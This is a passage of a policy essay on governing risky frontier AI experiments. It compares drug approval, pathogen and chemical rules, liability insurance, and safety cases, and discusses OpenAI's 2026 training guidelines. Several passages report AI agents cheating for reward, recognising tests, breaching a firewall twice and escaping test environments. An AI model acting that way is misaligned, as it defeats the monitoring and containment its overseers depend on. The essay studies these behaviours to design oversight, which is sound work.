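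This system helps victims collect money quickly and gives operators a financial interest in one another's reactors. But $16 billion is about 0.3 per cent of the harm in the example. To change the developer's decision, an insurer would have to provide more than $500 billion of cover on top of the developer's own assets. Reactors also need a government licence, so the nuclear precedent does not show that insurance alone could control such a risk.

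### Approval before a product or experiment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and some people want a similar agency for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed.

A regulator's power to block a product changes what companies do long before the decision. Because the FDA usually demands stronger evidence than a company would need to satisfy itself, companies have a reason to run more tests and follow the agency's methods. They also want to keep a good reputation with the agency because they expect to submit other products later. An AI developer that releases several models a year would have a similar motive if it needed approval for each one.

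But this system depends on conditions that frontier AI meets only partly. Carpenter and Ezell warn that simply copying drug regulation would work badly for AI. The table compares their account of medicines with the situation in AI.

| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | Usually one molecule | A model that staff retrain, connect to new tools and split into versions |
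| Known developers | Patents and the cost of research make companies visible | Only a few companies work at the frontier, but others can modify models with public weights |
| Tests that measure the danger | Many known harms, such as liver damage, with statistics on how often they occur | No complete list of harms and few reliable probabilities |
| Knowledge of which tests take place | Companies register a drug before they study it in people | Companies can test models on private computers |
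| A way to spot unapproved development | Doctors, health insurers and drug enforcement agencies make it hard to hide | A developer can rent computing power in another country |

Approval is more practical for frontier AI than for most software because there are few frontier developers. Measuring the danger is a harder problem. A regulator can't let thousands of models escape to see how often the result is catastrophic, the way it can count liver injuries among thousands of patients taking a drug.

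If an AI model could cause a disaster during training, a decision about whether to allow its sale would come too late. Permission to study a drug in people is therefore a more relevant comparison than permission to sell it, although people who compare AI with medicines usually have sales in mind. Companies first test a drug on animals, then check for basic toxicity in a small group of people, and only later treat larger groups of patients. An AI regulator could require similar stages and allow a model more access to tools and networks after each successful one.

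Some research on pathogens and chemicals also needs permission first. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it holds any of the most dangerous pathogens or toxins on a federal list. It needs specific approval for certain experiments, including some that would make a listed pathogen resistant to drugs. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical and wait for the agency's decision, though small amounts for research are largely exempt. Field tests of new pesticides generally need a permit if they cover more than ten acres of land.

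Stix and colleagues examined rules for several hazardous industries and gave most attention to pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, because the harm they can cause is most like harm from AI in speed, scale and irreversibility. They found common themes, including risk assessment, official oversight, limits on who may use the material, and sharing safety information with people who need it. They recommend similar measures inside AI companies, such as different levels of access for different staff and a safety report before a system is used internally.

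Rules for chemicals and pesticides depend partly on quantity, because a small amount can usually do only limited harm. Quantity is a poor guide for pathogens, since a few cells can multiply. AI poses a similar problem. An agent in a small test could copy itself if it gained access to enough computers, and a thief could copy its weights. A rule that exempted every small AI test would therefore miss some dangerous ones.

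### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a planned activity is acceptably safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and argue that AI companies and governments could too. Safety cases suit a changing technology because the developer must explain why its particular plan is safe, so the regulator does not have to list every precaution in advance.

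On 28 September 2026, during its second training pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

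Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding agents that cheat, check whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition would block further training. After a safety analysis, they should let their own models search for ways out of the test environment and close any the models find. They should keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter.

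*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. They would include the research head or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

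The link to performance reviews is sensible because a fine against the company might never affect the people who choose the test. The shared veto helps only if the reviewers think independently. If three reviewers each miss 30 per cent of serious faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss a given fault less than 3 per cent of the time. If they rely on the same incomplete report and want to meet the same deadline, they could all miss it nearly 30 per cent of the time.

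The same company would therefore write the safety case, judge it and benefit from the run. OpenAI's board has some power to intervene. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework already required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release them. None of this gives anyone outside the company a veto.

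The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. Read literally, they would not have covered the hacking tests that led to the July breach, because those tests were evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The company also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders would need to read some of the safety cases to learn how demanding the reviews are.

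Even an independent judge might struggle to assess safety cases for advanced AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first decide which parts of the world belong to the system and what environment it will operate in. They usually assume that people will use it as intended. These steps are difficult for an agent that may leave its intended environment and use tools that nobody gave it. Long concludes that engineers cannot simply apply the established methods to advanced AI, because doing so raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems behave.

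Whatever scientists eventually learn about intelligence, a judge could still reject a poor safety case, such as one that relies on a firewall agents have already got through twice. Reviewers could also assign someone to argue that the plan is unsafe, since a team that has to justify its own run will tend to look for reassuring evidence.

OpenAI's later proposals leave largely open who would judge whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient. In a blog post on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reported that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According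 to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI's preferred measure of capability also relies on figures from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. If the government assessors could reject a safety case, their review would become a form of prior approval. That would be a much stronger safeguard than a company's promise to review itself, provided the government could recruit people who understood the evidence.

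### The case against strict control in advance

Prior control is difficult mainly because nobody knows the probabilities. The example assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. If the true chance were one in a million, the quick test would add an expected harm of only $5 million, and spending $100 million to avoid it would be wasteful. A regulator that required the careful test for every remote possibility could stop a lot of useful research.

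Still, the regulator would not need an exact figure. With the other numbers unchanged, the careful test is worthwhile for society if the added risk exceeds 1 in 50,000. Without a rule, the developer would choose it only if the risk exceeded 1 in 5,000. Between those levels, the developer would take a risk that society should refuse. A regulator could concentrate on tests that most experts placed in or above that range, though experts may disagree about the risk by more than a factor of ten.

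Prior control could also prevent tests that reveal danger. For example, a ban on risky hacking tests could leave everyone ignorant of what a model can do. Slow approval could also discourage engineers from trying unusual experiments that need a long application. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving a test environment once for many similar tests, and by allowing a dangerous model's first tests only in the strictest conditions. It would have to reinspect the environment after any major change.

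Large companies would find strict rules easier to afford. Shavell warned that asset and insurance requirements may keep out firms with few assets, even when society would benefit from their work. In the example, a rule requiring $1 trillion in assets would exclude almost every company. A university that studies small models should not have to meet the same conditions. But a small company with a model that could cause a catastrophe is no safer than a large one, and it could pay even less of the damage.

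Another objection is that developers would suffer from a catastrophe too. Their leaders and staff have lives and families to protect, which the $500 billion in the example does not include. If the leaders valued their own safety at more than another $500 billion, they would choose the careful test. Altman and Brockman may well have been sincere when they wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future.

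The possibility of a catastrophe gives everyone at a company a reason to be careful, but they will act on it only if they believe that the danger is real and that their caution would reduce it. An overconfident leader may think the chance is one in a billion. Another may accept that it is one in 10,000 but expect a less careful rival to run the test anyway. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams cut safety even though they shared the danger. Shared danger is still a reason to expect some caution, and it also gives developers a reason to accept rules that bind their rivals.

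### Which experiments can stay lightly monitored

Most AI experiments do not need prior approval. Before an experiment begins, the developer can work out the worst harm that could plausibly follow if its containment and monitors failed. Light monitoring is enough if the developer could pay for all the harm to outsiders and someone could stop and repair it. If either condition isn't met, people outside the company should review the plan before the experiment starts.

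A small model on a computer with no network connection would usually pass, even if engineers expected it to fail often. So would many experiments on models with weights that anyone can download, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. But the experiment would no longer pass if engineers gave such a model hacking tools and an internet connection.

The amount of computing an experiment uses is only a rough guide to the harm it could cause. A test in which a frontier model spends one afternoon looking for a way out of its environment may use little computing, yet an escape could be serious. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study its models' behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Starting with smaller experiments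 is sensible as long as they do not use a model that is already dangerous. At the time, OpenAI required its strictest security for any work with Astra or with models built for hacking, and for all other hacking-related work, whatever its size.

A developer could keep ordinary logs for experiments that pass and let outsiders inspect a random sample. The inspectors would mainly check whether the developer had classified the experiments honestly, because the developer would have a reason to describe a risky test as harmless. The classification would lapse when engineers retrained the model, gave it new tools or connected it to another network. It should also lapse if an agent did something the developer had ruled out, even if no harm followed.
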